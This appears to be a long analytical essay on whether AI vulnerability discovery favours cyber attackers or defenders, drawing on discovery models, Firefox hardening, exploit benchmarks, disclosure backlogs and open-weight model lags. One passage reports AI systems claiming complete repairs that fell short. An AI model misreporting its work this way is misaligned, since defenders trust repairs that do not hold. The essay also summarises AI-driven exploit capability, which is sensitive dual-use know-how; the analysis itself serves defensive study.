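When each side finds only 20 flaws, they rarely find the same one, so the defenders' work deprives attackers of less than half a flaw on average. Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws therefore does little to stop attackers, and the formula supports his argument at that level of effort. Once defenders have found most of the flaws, however, attackers find few that defenders have missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as one along half of it, because an invader can go around the shorter wall.

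Defenders reach the favorable stage only if repairing a flaw stops attackers from using it and defenders can find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship defending against missiles could meet the equivalent of the second condition, because too many interceptors would get in each other's way. In that case, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the number that hit the ship.

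The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that each side's finds are independent of the other's. If both sides use similar tools, they may find more of the same flaws, which helps defenders. If both find the same 500 flaws, attackers have none that defenders missed, compared with 250 if the finds are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might increase this overlap and called its short-term effect ambiguous. The duplicate reports that Linux maintainers now see daily may be a sign of this overlap.

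### A head start for fast and slow defenders

The formula has no dates in it, so it can't show what a head start achieves. An example with invented numbers can. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws that neither side knows about. Defenders find and repair each flaw at a monthly rate *d*, and attackers find each one at a rate *a*. At a rate of 0.05, a side finds about 5 percent of the remaining flaws each month. At 0.5, it finds about 39 percent. After *t* months, the number of unrepaired flaws that attackers know about is

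1,000 × *e*<sup>−*dt*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sup>−*at*</sup>)

The first factor after 1,000 is the share of flaws that defenders have not repaired, and the second is the share that attackers have found. The table's last column adds up the months in which attackers can use each flaw, so one flaw that stays usable for ten months counts the same as ten flaws that stay usable for one month each.

| Defenders' rate | Attackers' rate | Defenders' head start | Peak number of usable flaws | Peak, in months after attackers start | Total flaw-months |
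|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | None | 250 | 13.9 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 250 | 1.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 months | 34 | 1.4 | 135 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | None | 715 | 4.8 | 18,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 months | 586 | 4.8 | 14,900 |

If a new model makes both sides ten times faster, the peak stays at 250 but comes after about six weeks instead of 14 months. With equal rates, the peak always comes when defenders have repaired half the flaws and attackers have found half, so a quarter of all the flaws are known to attackers and still unrepaired. The total exposure falls by 90 percent because defenders finish sooner. Faster discovery therefore helps defenders in the long run, but it gives them much less time to prepare for the worst month.

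With a four-month head start, fast defenders repair 865 of the 1,000 flaws before attackers begin, and the peak falls from 250 to 34. Supporters of a head start hope for this situation.

The same head start does much less if attackers speed up and defenders don't. Defenders repair only 181 flaws in the four months, so the peak falls from 715 to 586. They would need a head start of about five years to bring it down to 34. With no head start, doubling their repair rate from 0.05 to 0.1 would lower the peak to 582 and cut total exposure by more than half. For slow defenders, help with repairs can therefore be more useful than a few months of exclusive access to a model that finds flaws.

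The rate *d* covers the whole process until users have installed the repair. A model that finds flaws ten times faster won't make *d* ten times higher if the later steps take as long as before.

### What new code changes

So far, the supply of flaws only shrinks. Real programmers keep adding features, and some of the new code has flaws. If they add *b* flaws a month, the number that attackers can use no longer falls to zero. In the long run it settles at

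*b* × *a* / (*d* × (*a* + *d*))

With 20 new flaws a month, attackers can use 200 at any time if both rates are 0.05, and 20 if both are 0.5. Faster discovery still helps defenders. But if AI also leads programmers to write more code and add 200 flaws a month instead of 20, attackers can again use 200 at any time, even with the faster rates.

New flaws also make a head start less valuable. The table assumes that both sides find flaws at a rate of 0.5.

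| New flaws per month | Peak with no head start | Peak with a 4-month head start | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 34 | 0 |
| 20 | 255 | 48 | 20 |
| 200 | 313 | 206 | 200 |

A head start helps defenders clear old flaws, but it doesn't affect how many flaws remain in the long run. That depends on how many flaws programmers add and how quickly defenders repair them. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly think automated tools would decisively favor defense if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their software faster than new ones appear.

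Searching new code for flaws before release lowers *b* itself. If programmers add 200 flaws a month but catch 180 before release, only 20 reach users.

### Lohn's list

AI could affect all of these rates at once. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 more general claims about cyber conflict, then considered how better AI would affect each. Many of the 44 concern matters such as escalation between states, but several apply directly to the example.

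| Effect on Lohn's list | What it changes in the example | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| More code and services to protect | More new flaws | Attackers |
| Code that is more or less secure | More or fewer new flaws | Either |
| Rewriting of insecure code | Fewer existing flaws | Defenders |
| Discovery of flaws | Both sides' rates | Either |
| Faster writing of repairs | Defenders' rate | Defenders |
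| Faster testing of repairs | Defenders' rate | Defenders |
| More attacks on flaws that are hard to repair | Flaws that stay usable for years | Attackers |

Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors offense or defense. Counting the effects that favor each side wouldn't provide one, because a large effect could outweigh several small ones.

He thinks AI could help defenders more by speeding up the testing of updates than by writing repairs, because writing a repair has rarely been the slowest step. He also notes that some flaws have no good repair. A flaw in a chip's design may be impossible to fix with software, or the fix may slow the computer so much that its owner refuses it. If 50 of the 1,000 flaws in the example were of this kind, attackers would eventually know all 50, however long the head start.

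Lohn describes his assessments as preliminary, and he wrote them before models such as Mythos Preview existed. Later evidence can test some of them.

### Whether AI repairs as well as it attacks

In their game, which favored a 24-week head start, Landolt and colleagues assumed that repair takes longer than attack. A group that includes Landolt has since tested how well AI systems do each job (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*). To test the models on flaws they could not look up, the group built five software environments around flaws with no public advisory or repair. Four used flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that the makers had not yet fixed. For the fifth, they constructed a variant of a protocol.

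Seven AI systems tried to exploit and repair the same flaws, with up to three hours for each task. A successful repair had to stop the attack and keep the software working. The researchers wrote programs to score the results from 0 to 1, so no AI model judged them.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
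| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. The scores are not success rates, and repair and attack are scored by different criteria, so a gap of 0.1 has no precise meaning. The zero scores are more informative. In two environments, no system earned any credit for a repair, although some made progress on an attack. But the researchers chose software they knew well, and five environments can't represent software in general. Repair also scored higher in two further environments that tested cryptography.

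Systems with the same repair score could also differ widely on attack. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 0.217 on repair, but Claude Opus 5 scored 0.600 on attack and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.044. The choice between them would therefore matter much more to an attacker than to a defender who needed only repairs.

A separate test gives some idea of how progress affects the two skills. It used 209 publicly known memory flaws, which let a program read or write parts of memory that it shouldn't.

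| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

With the same supporting software, GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. It could have repaired many more, since GPT-5.3-Codex had left 34 unrepaired. This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a better model raises *a* and *d* equally.

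Heldt and colleagues also checked whether repairs kept attackers out by trying other exploits on the same version of the software after a defender's changes had stopped the first. At least one succeeded in 92 of 524 such test intervals, or about 18 percent, so stopping one attack is weak evidence that a flaw is gone. The 18 percent is not a failure rate for finished repairs, because some intervals captured unfinished work and many came from the same sessions.

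In another experiment, an AI attacker could read each new patch and respond to it. Attackers won 115 of 117 rounds, but the researchers also counted a round as an attacker's win if the patch broke the software. They reviewed only five rounds in detail, so it is unknown how many of the 115 wins involved a successful attack. In at least one round, a patch stopped the original exploit, and the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it.

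Failed repairs do the most damage when defenders think the repairs worked. In the nonpublic environments, the AI systems fell short of full credit in 9 of the 12 scored cases where they had reported a complete repair. Suppose 10 percent of the repairs in the 1,000-flaw example fail and nobody checks them again. Attackers will eventually be able to use about 100 flaws that defenders believe are fixed, even if the defenders had a head start.

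When the researchers told the systems where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three of the five environments. Maintainers often know where to look, which is one reason to expect them to get more out of a model than these tests suggest.

### Firefox

Mozilla's work on the Firefox browser is the best-documented attempt to find and repair every flaw in a large program. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included repairs for 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 repairs. Mozilla reaches the conclusion implied by Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, arguing that the number of defects is finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all."

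Mozilla's reasoning starts from the flaws that skilled people can find but automated tools can't. An attacker needs only one such flaw and can search for months, while Mozilla would have to find them all. If a model can find every flaw an expert can, Mozilla can search the whole browser cheaply and the attacker loses that advantage.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* classifies 180 of the 271 flaws as high in severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla repaired a total of 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla also had to build a system that ran the model on many parts of the browser at once, discarded duplicates and tracked each repair until it shipped.

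Not all of the 271 flaws repaired in Firefox were ready-made ways to attack its users. Mozilla generally doesn't write exploits to check whether a flaw is usable, and it assigns the high rating based on symptoms such as the kind of crash. But an attacker usually needs to chain several flaws together to get past the browser's barriers, and repairing one can break the chain, so even a flaw that is useless on its own may be worth fixing.

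Firefox has not run out of flaws. Mozilla said in its detailed account that it had not yet found them all, and in November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The drop from 271 to 81 is consistent with a shrinking supply but does not establish one, because a different model found the later flaws, perhaps with more or less searching, and programmers had changed the browser in the meantime. Mozilla could measure the supply by running the same model with the same budget on the same version several times, repairing the flaws after each run, and seeing how quickly the number of new ones falls.

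Public counts of flaws won't settle whether faster discovery favors repair or attack either. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally found memory flaws under one public identifier and now publishes a separate advisory for each. The count could therefore rise even if Firefox had fewer flaws. Other companies don't have to assign identifiers to flaws they find themselves.

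The repair work is ongoing. Firefox's engineers now spend 27 percent of their effort on security repairs, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google made a record 429 repairs to its Chrome browser in June, according to the same report. *Stronger with every update* (Google, 2026) describes how Chrome's developers have automated part of the work by using Google's Gemini models to find flaws, rank them and write repairs. At the end of September, updates to the two browsers fixed more than 100 further flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Over 100 Vulnerabilities*).

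Few organizations could do what Mozilla did. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) object that the argument from a finite supply depends on defenders investing in defense. Many companies rely on old software and have few security staff, perhaps because they don't expect to be attacked. That expectation may have been reasonable when each attack took a skilled person's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks cheaper, and so more common against companies that were previously not worth attacking. In the example, such a company has a low *d* while the attackers' *a* rises, so a four-month head start achieves little.

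Firefox users benefit from Mozilla's work without having to find flaws themselves. But Murphy and Stone point out that many companies also run their own software, which no outside maker will check for flaws.

### Removing a whole kind of flaw

Defenders can sometimes make a whole group of flaws harmless with a single change, including flaws that nobody has found. For example, researchers had repeatedly escaped from one of Firefox's protective barriers by altering prototypes, which are templates that other parts of a program copy. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing each route separately. When it later read the logs of its AI searches for flaws, it found many attempts to use the same trick, all of which had failed.

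Mozilla also writes parts of Firefox in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Mozilla says it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of older code, and Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw. Lohn expects AI to help defenders partly by rewriting insecure code, especially in open-source projects whose maintainers lack the time.

Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and having a computer check the proof. Unlike a search for flaws, which can miss some, a correct proof covers every case within its terms. The method has been too expensive for most software. The best-known example, the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

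AI could lower the cost of formally verifying software by writing the proofs. Murphy and Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may then be able to verify all their software, but think most companies are far from doing so.

Each proof has limits. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel's specification requires, but a proof can be much narrower. Suppose a model proved that the image library in the earlier example can't make a memory error while opening a single file of up to one megabyte. The proof would rule out an attack through the missing check with such a file, but it wouldn't cover a two-megabyte file or a document viewer that opens several images at once.

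A proof of memory safety also doesn't cover other kinds of mistake. The hospital's software could show one patient's records to another without any memory error, because a programmer forgot to check who was asking. Someone has to think of each property before anyone can prove it. The proof relies on the chip, and the tools that turn the code into a running program, working as expected. It also applies to only one version of the code. If the volunteers add a feature, they need a new proof, though a model that wrote the first one could probably help with the second.

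Despite these limits, proofs have an advantage over better searching, because no model can find a flaw that a correct proof has ruled out. A search with today's models may miss flaws that a stronger model would find, so attackers can benefit from each new generation.

### The growing volume of AI-written code

AI is also adding to the code that defenders have to protect. Lohn expects it to produce more software, and more complex software, than people would have written without it. The effect on the number of flaws depends on the quality of the code and how well people check it. If AI triples the amount of new code and halves the number of flaws per line, the new code will still contain 50 percent more flaws. If AI multiplies the amount of new code by ten and the number of flaws per line stays the same, developers will have to catch 90 percent of the new flaws before release to keep the total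 from rising.

Large software makers may be able to catch some flaws before users receive them. Mozilla, for example, plans to have models check each change as programmers submit it. Carlini and colleagues' optimism about the long run depends on this kind of checking. That optimism seems reasonable for browsers and operating systems, whose makers have money, expert staff and early access to new models.

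There are two reasons for doubt even in those cases. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and that flaws could grow in complexity at least as fast as the tools for finding them. Its claim that defects are findable depends partly on people having designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about. Murphy and Stone also note that fixing a flaw or rewriting a program for security can introduce new flaws, so a team that accepts hundreds of AI-written patches without careful review may undo some of its own work.

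AI might also repeat its mistakes. Lohn warns that if a few models write much of the world's software, the same weakness could appear in programs from companies that have never shared code. An attacker who learned to recognize the weakness could look for it everywhere. Defenders could search for it too, and developers could instruct their models to vary how they write code, but repairing one company's program would not fix the others.

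Defenders are weakest at protecting small programs that people have AI write for their own use. Suppose a hospital clerk asks a model for a booking page, and the hospital puts it on the internet. Nobody maintains the page, and a researcher who found a flaw might not know whom to tell. Before AI, few skilled attackers would have spent a week studying a page that only one hospital used. Now an attacker can have a model study it for a few dollars, and giving Mozilla or Microsoft early access to that model does not repair the page.

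## Whether repairs reach systems in time

Saxe and Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead partly because defenders control the software under attack and can remove its flaws. The argument holds only if whoever can repair a flaw can also get the repair installed on the affected machines. A cloud company can often do both within a day. For most other software, one group writes the repair, another ships it and a third installs it. Attackers can start working on an attack as soon as the first group publishes the repair.

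### How a repair reveals the flaw

In open-source software, the lines changed in a repair show where the mistake was. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, but it can't hide the code. It describes security repairs as ordinary improvements until they ship, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). With closed software such as Windows, attackers must compare the old and new versions of the finished program, which is harder because the names and structure that programmers rely on are missing.

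In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how far Anthropic's models shorten that time. The researchers chose 18 repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The median gap between the public code change and the release containing it was 19 days. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and the engine before and after the repair, but no internet access. The model first had to cause a crash that the repair prevents, then turn the crash into control of the program. The researchers ran a similar test on 21 repairs to the core of Windows, without giving the models source code.

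| Model | Firefox: crashes (of 18) | Firefox: working exploits | Windows: crashes (of 21) | Windows: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90 percent of a customer's machines and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this schedule relatively fast.

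The tests cover only part of an attack. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, the exploits worked against the engine alone, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. An attacker also has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Still, the comparison between the two models supported restriction in June. Opus 4.8, which the public could use, came fairly close to Mythos Preview at causing crashes but was far behind at writing exploits, even with its safeguards off.

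By October an open-weight model could attack the whole browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August. For each Firefox release, the model had only the information that was public on the release date. It had to find repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and use them to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and no provider's safeguards blocked it. The team allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12.

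These six successes were not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on October 27 after Epoch AI reported it. Later versions may therefore be harder to attack. The team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000 for a first success. About the same amount spent on Chrome produced no working attack. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models favor attackers overall.

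Some real attackers already move this quickly. Digital Today reports that attackers attacked one programming tool 20 hours after its flaw became public and another less than 10 hours after, though speed alone doesn't show that they used AI.

### Where repairs stall

The fullest public record of what happens to flaws found by AI is Anthropic's count of the ones its models have found in open-source software, most of it from the Glasswing period. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

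| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The first delay is in checking possible flaws. Outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of them, and Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. The company has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. To get around the delay, it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. In October it also launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves.

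When reports are sent unchecked, maintainers have to verify them. The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate doesn't apply to findings they never saw. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that 19 of the 25 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. Curl is unusually well checked, so reports on other projects may identify more real vulnerabilities.

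Writing the repair causes the next delay. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 were with maintainers. Patrick Garrity, writing for VulnCheck, said the numbers looked like "a staggering failure."

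That reading is too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own total of 629 repairs includes the 217 and adds fixes that maintainers had released but the ledger had not yet marked. Roughly 400 of the 4,866 flaws therefore had a repair that the ledger did not show. The ledger also omits flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. Many of the reports were also recent, since the ledger listed only about 2,300 findings as reported or fixed in early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). More than half of the November total was added in the two months after that. Even so, only 12 percent of the reported flaws had a repair seven months after Glasswing began.

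Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on November 11. Five days later it announced the shorter disclosure deadlines that start in January, without mentioning VulnCheck. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that AI can now help write repairs and that other people are increasingly finding the same flaws. It also discloses that Anthropic had not published some serious flaws after the existing 90-day deadline passed. The maintainers of the affected software got 30 more days. A shorter deadline may lead a company to assign more engineers to a repair, which a volunteer project cannot do. Anthropic says it will send a draft repair where possible and agree on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports.

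Large companies can write repairs much faster, which leaves their customers with more to install. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Microsoft bundles many repairs into one update, so customers don't have to install each one separately. But a larger bundle changes more code, which gives a cautious hospital more reason to test it first and gives attackers more repairs to study.

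Installation is often the longest delay. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch. Faster discovery does little to shorten this delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw takes 30 days to find, 10 to check and 20 to repair, and that the repair takes 15 days to release and 90 to install, for a total of 165 days. If AI makes finding and repairing ten times faster, the total falls to 120 days, but the repair is still visible for 105 days before it is installed. An attacker who needs 30 days to turn the repair into an exploit can use the exploit for 75 days. If AI cuts those 30 days to one, the attacker can use it for 104.

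### Organizations and machines that fall behind

Defenders have an advantage when one organization controls every step of repairing its own systems, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic, for example, said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so this number isn't directly comparable with the 629 open-source repairs.

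| System | Who has to act once a repair exists | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | The company that runs it | Testing |
| Self-updating browser | The maker, then each user, who restarts it | Release schedule, people who don't restart |
| Hospital equipment | The equipment's maker, then the hospital | Only the maker can change the software |
| Industrial controls | The maker, then the plant | The plant can rarely shut down |
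| Abandoned package | Whoever still uses it | Nobody releases a repair |

Firefox is close to the best case for getting repairs to users quickly. Mozilla was already releasing updates roughly weekly by June, yet GLM-5.3 could still attack the September and October versions before repairs reached users. A factory that stops its machines for maintenance twice a year can't update that often, and Xiao and colleagues expect such systems to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper. Anthropic's new deadlines make an exception for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard, because makers can't always fix those in 30 or 45 days.

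Murphy and Stone call the companies that lag behind "trailing-edge organizations" and expect cheaper attacks to reach them. To use invented figures, if an attack takes $20,000 of skilled work and a small clinic would pay an average of $8,000 in ransom, attackers will look elsewhere. If AI lowers the cost to $3,000, the clinic becomes a profitable target even though nothing about it has changed.

Murphy and Stone argue that catching up with today's best companies won't be enough, because attackers will also have exploits sooner. A company that installed every repair within two weeks would have done so before most of the exploits in Mandiant's 2020 analysis appeared, but it would be too late for all eight of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits.

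The argument probably overstates the danger from any single unpatched flaw, because attackers use only a small share of the flaws that become public. A small IT team could in principle install only the repairs that matter, but those are getting harder to identify. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to cause a crash and at least one to take full control.

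### Remedies, and whether they need restricted models

Automatic updates shorten the last step without requiring work from a clinic's staff. Makers can also give attackers less time by keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues advise, though an open-source project that does so gives up some outside review. Fast updates can also cause harm. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, including some in hospitals. Makers release updates in stages to catch such mistakes, but each stage gives attackers more time.

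Isolation suits machines that nobody can update. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate network that only a few computers can reach. It can also filter the scanner's traffic to block known attacks, which security staff call virtual patching. A filter written for one exploit may miss the next, so isolation works better when it blocks everything the scanner doesn't need. Developers can apply the same idea to software by removing features that few people use, which reduces the attack surface. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to do this in 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues. Such reduction "is the one thing that reliably works," according to the security researcher Halvar Flake, quoted in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026).

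Small organizations can have someone else make repairs for them. If 300 clinics use one hosted records system, its provider can repair it for all of them at once, although a successful attack on the provider would also reach all of them.

Many repairs never happen because the company able to prevent the damage often doesn't pay for it. If an update would cost an equipment maker $2 million and save its customers $10 million, it is worthwhile for everyone except the maker. Liability changes that by making the maker pay for the losses. The same rule might lead unpaid volunteers to stop publishing their code. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers commercial software and exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, but a hospital can't use it to recover its own business losses.

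None of these remedies requires a developer to withhold a model. Capable models help with some of the work, such as drafting repairs and testing updates, and public models can do much of that. The programmer who writes as jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that current models can find and fix flaws fast enough and that "the hard remaining part is deploying the fixes."

Restriction could still help by keeping exploits slow and expensive while organizations put the remedies in place. For Firefox, that period was short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and in September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had access to similarly capable models. The period may not be over for closed software such as Windows. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do to Windows repairs what Mythos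 Preview did, so withholding the best models may still protect users who update late. A browser developer can change its release schedule in a few months, but a hospital usually can't replace its scanners that quickly.

### Figures that would show repair gaining on attack

A falling backlog of unrepaired flaws would be one sign that repairs are keeping up with reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of 97 repairs. By November, the share repaired had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The backlog could also fall because Anthropic sent fewer reports, so a better measure is the share of flaws reported in a given month that are repaired within 90 days. Anthropic could calculate this from its own records.

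The time between a visible repair and its installation should also be compared with the time between that repair and a working exploit. Average installation times can hide the machines that matter most. For example, a hospital might install a repair on 1,000 office computers on day 11 and on 100 medical devices on day 300. If attackers have an exploit on day 1, the computers are exposed for a total of 10,000 machine-days and the devices for 29,900. The hospital could truthfully report that 91 percent of its machines had the repair within 11 days, but the other 9 percent account for about three quarters of the exposure.

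Installation dates for fixes are hard to get. Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired when the maintainer releases a fix, though it notes that a release doesn't guarantee many people have installed the fix. Browser makers could publish how quickly each update spreads, because browsers download updates from the maker's servers. The maker of an infusion pump that never connects to the internet has to ask the hospital, which may not know what version the pump is running.

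## Whether restriction keeps the capability from attackers

Many systems will run unpatched software for months or years, and withholding a model protects them only until attackers get something equally capable elsewhere. That delay is at most roughly as long as the open-weight lag. It largely determines *p*, the share of the extra harm that restriction prevents in the inequality *pA* > *D* + *C*.

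### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI estimated the lag by testing two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and comparing their release dates with those of closed models that had done about as well.

Most of the evidence came from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as attacking a website or working out what a finished program does. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight as needing an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty.

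| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

The costs use the developers' advertised prices and cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this network, so AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better.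 AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks to test on.

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had since narrowed. The price difference may matter as much to an attacker as the lag. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of ten Opus runs, an attacker could make more than 700 attempts with V4-Pro. Extra attempts can make up for a less reliable model, though not for one that lacks a skill the attack requires.

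The closed models in these comparisons date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with AISI that the model's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6. It also reports that GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for each stage of building an exploit, while Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. SecureWorld's *Alert* had earlier said in its headline that GLM-5.2 "just matched Mythos on bug-finding." Both could be right, because the headline was based on tests of detecting flaws. Open-weight models may catch up almost immediately in finding flaws but still be months behind in exploiting them.

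### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. According to the company's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of data. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws in controlled environments, and its ability to exploit them grew faster than the company expected.

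GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and expertise could have trained them further itself. A policy that only withholds new models would not prevent this.

The table gives some of Z.ai's own results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
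| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits in 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the Fable 5 scores on the first two tests to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little, since all five models scored within eight points of each other. The exploit tests separate the models better, and on those GLM-5.3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 but remained well behind the other two. Its ExploitBench score was close to the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, though the two testers ran the benchmark differently.

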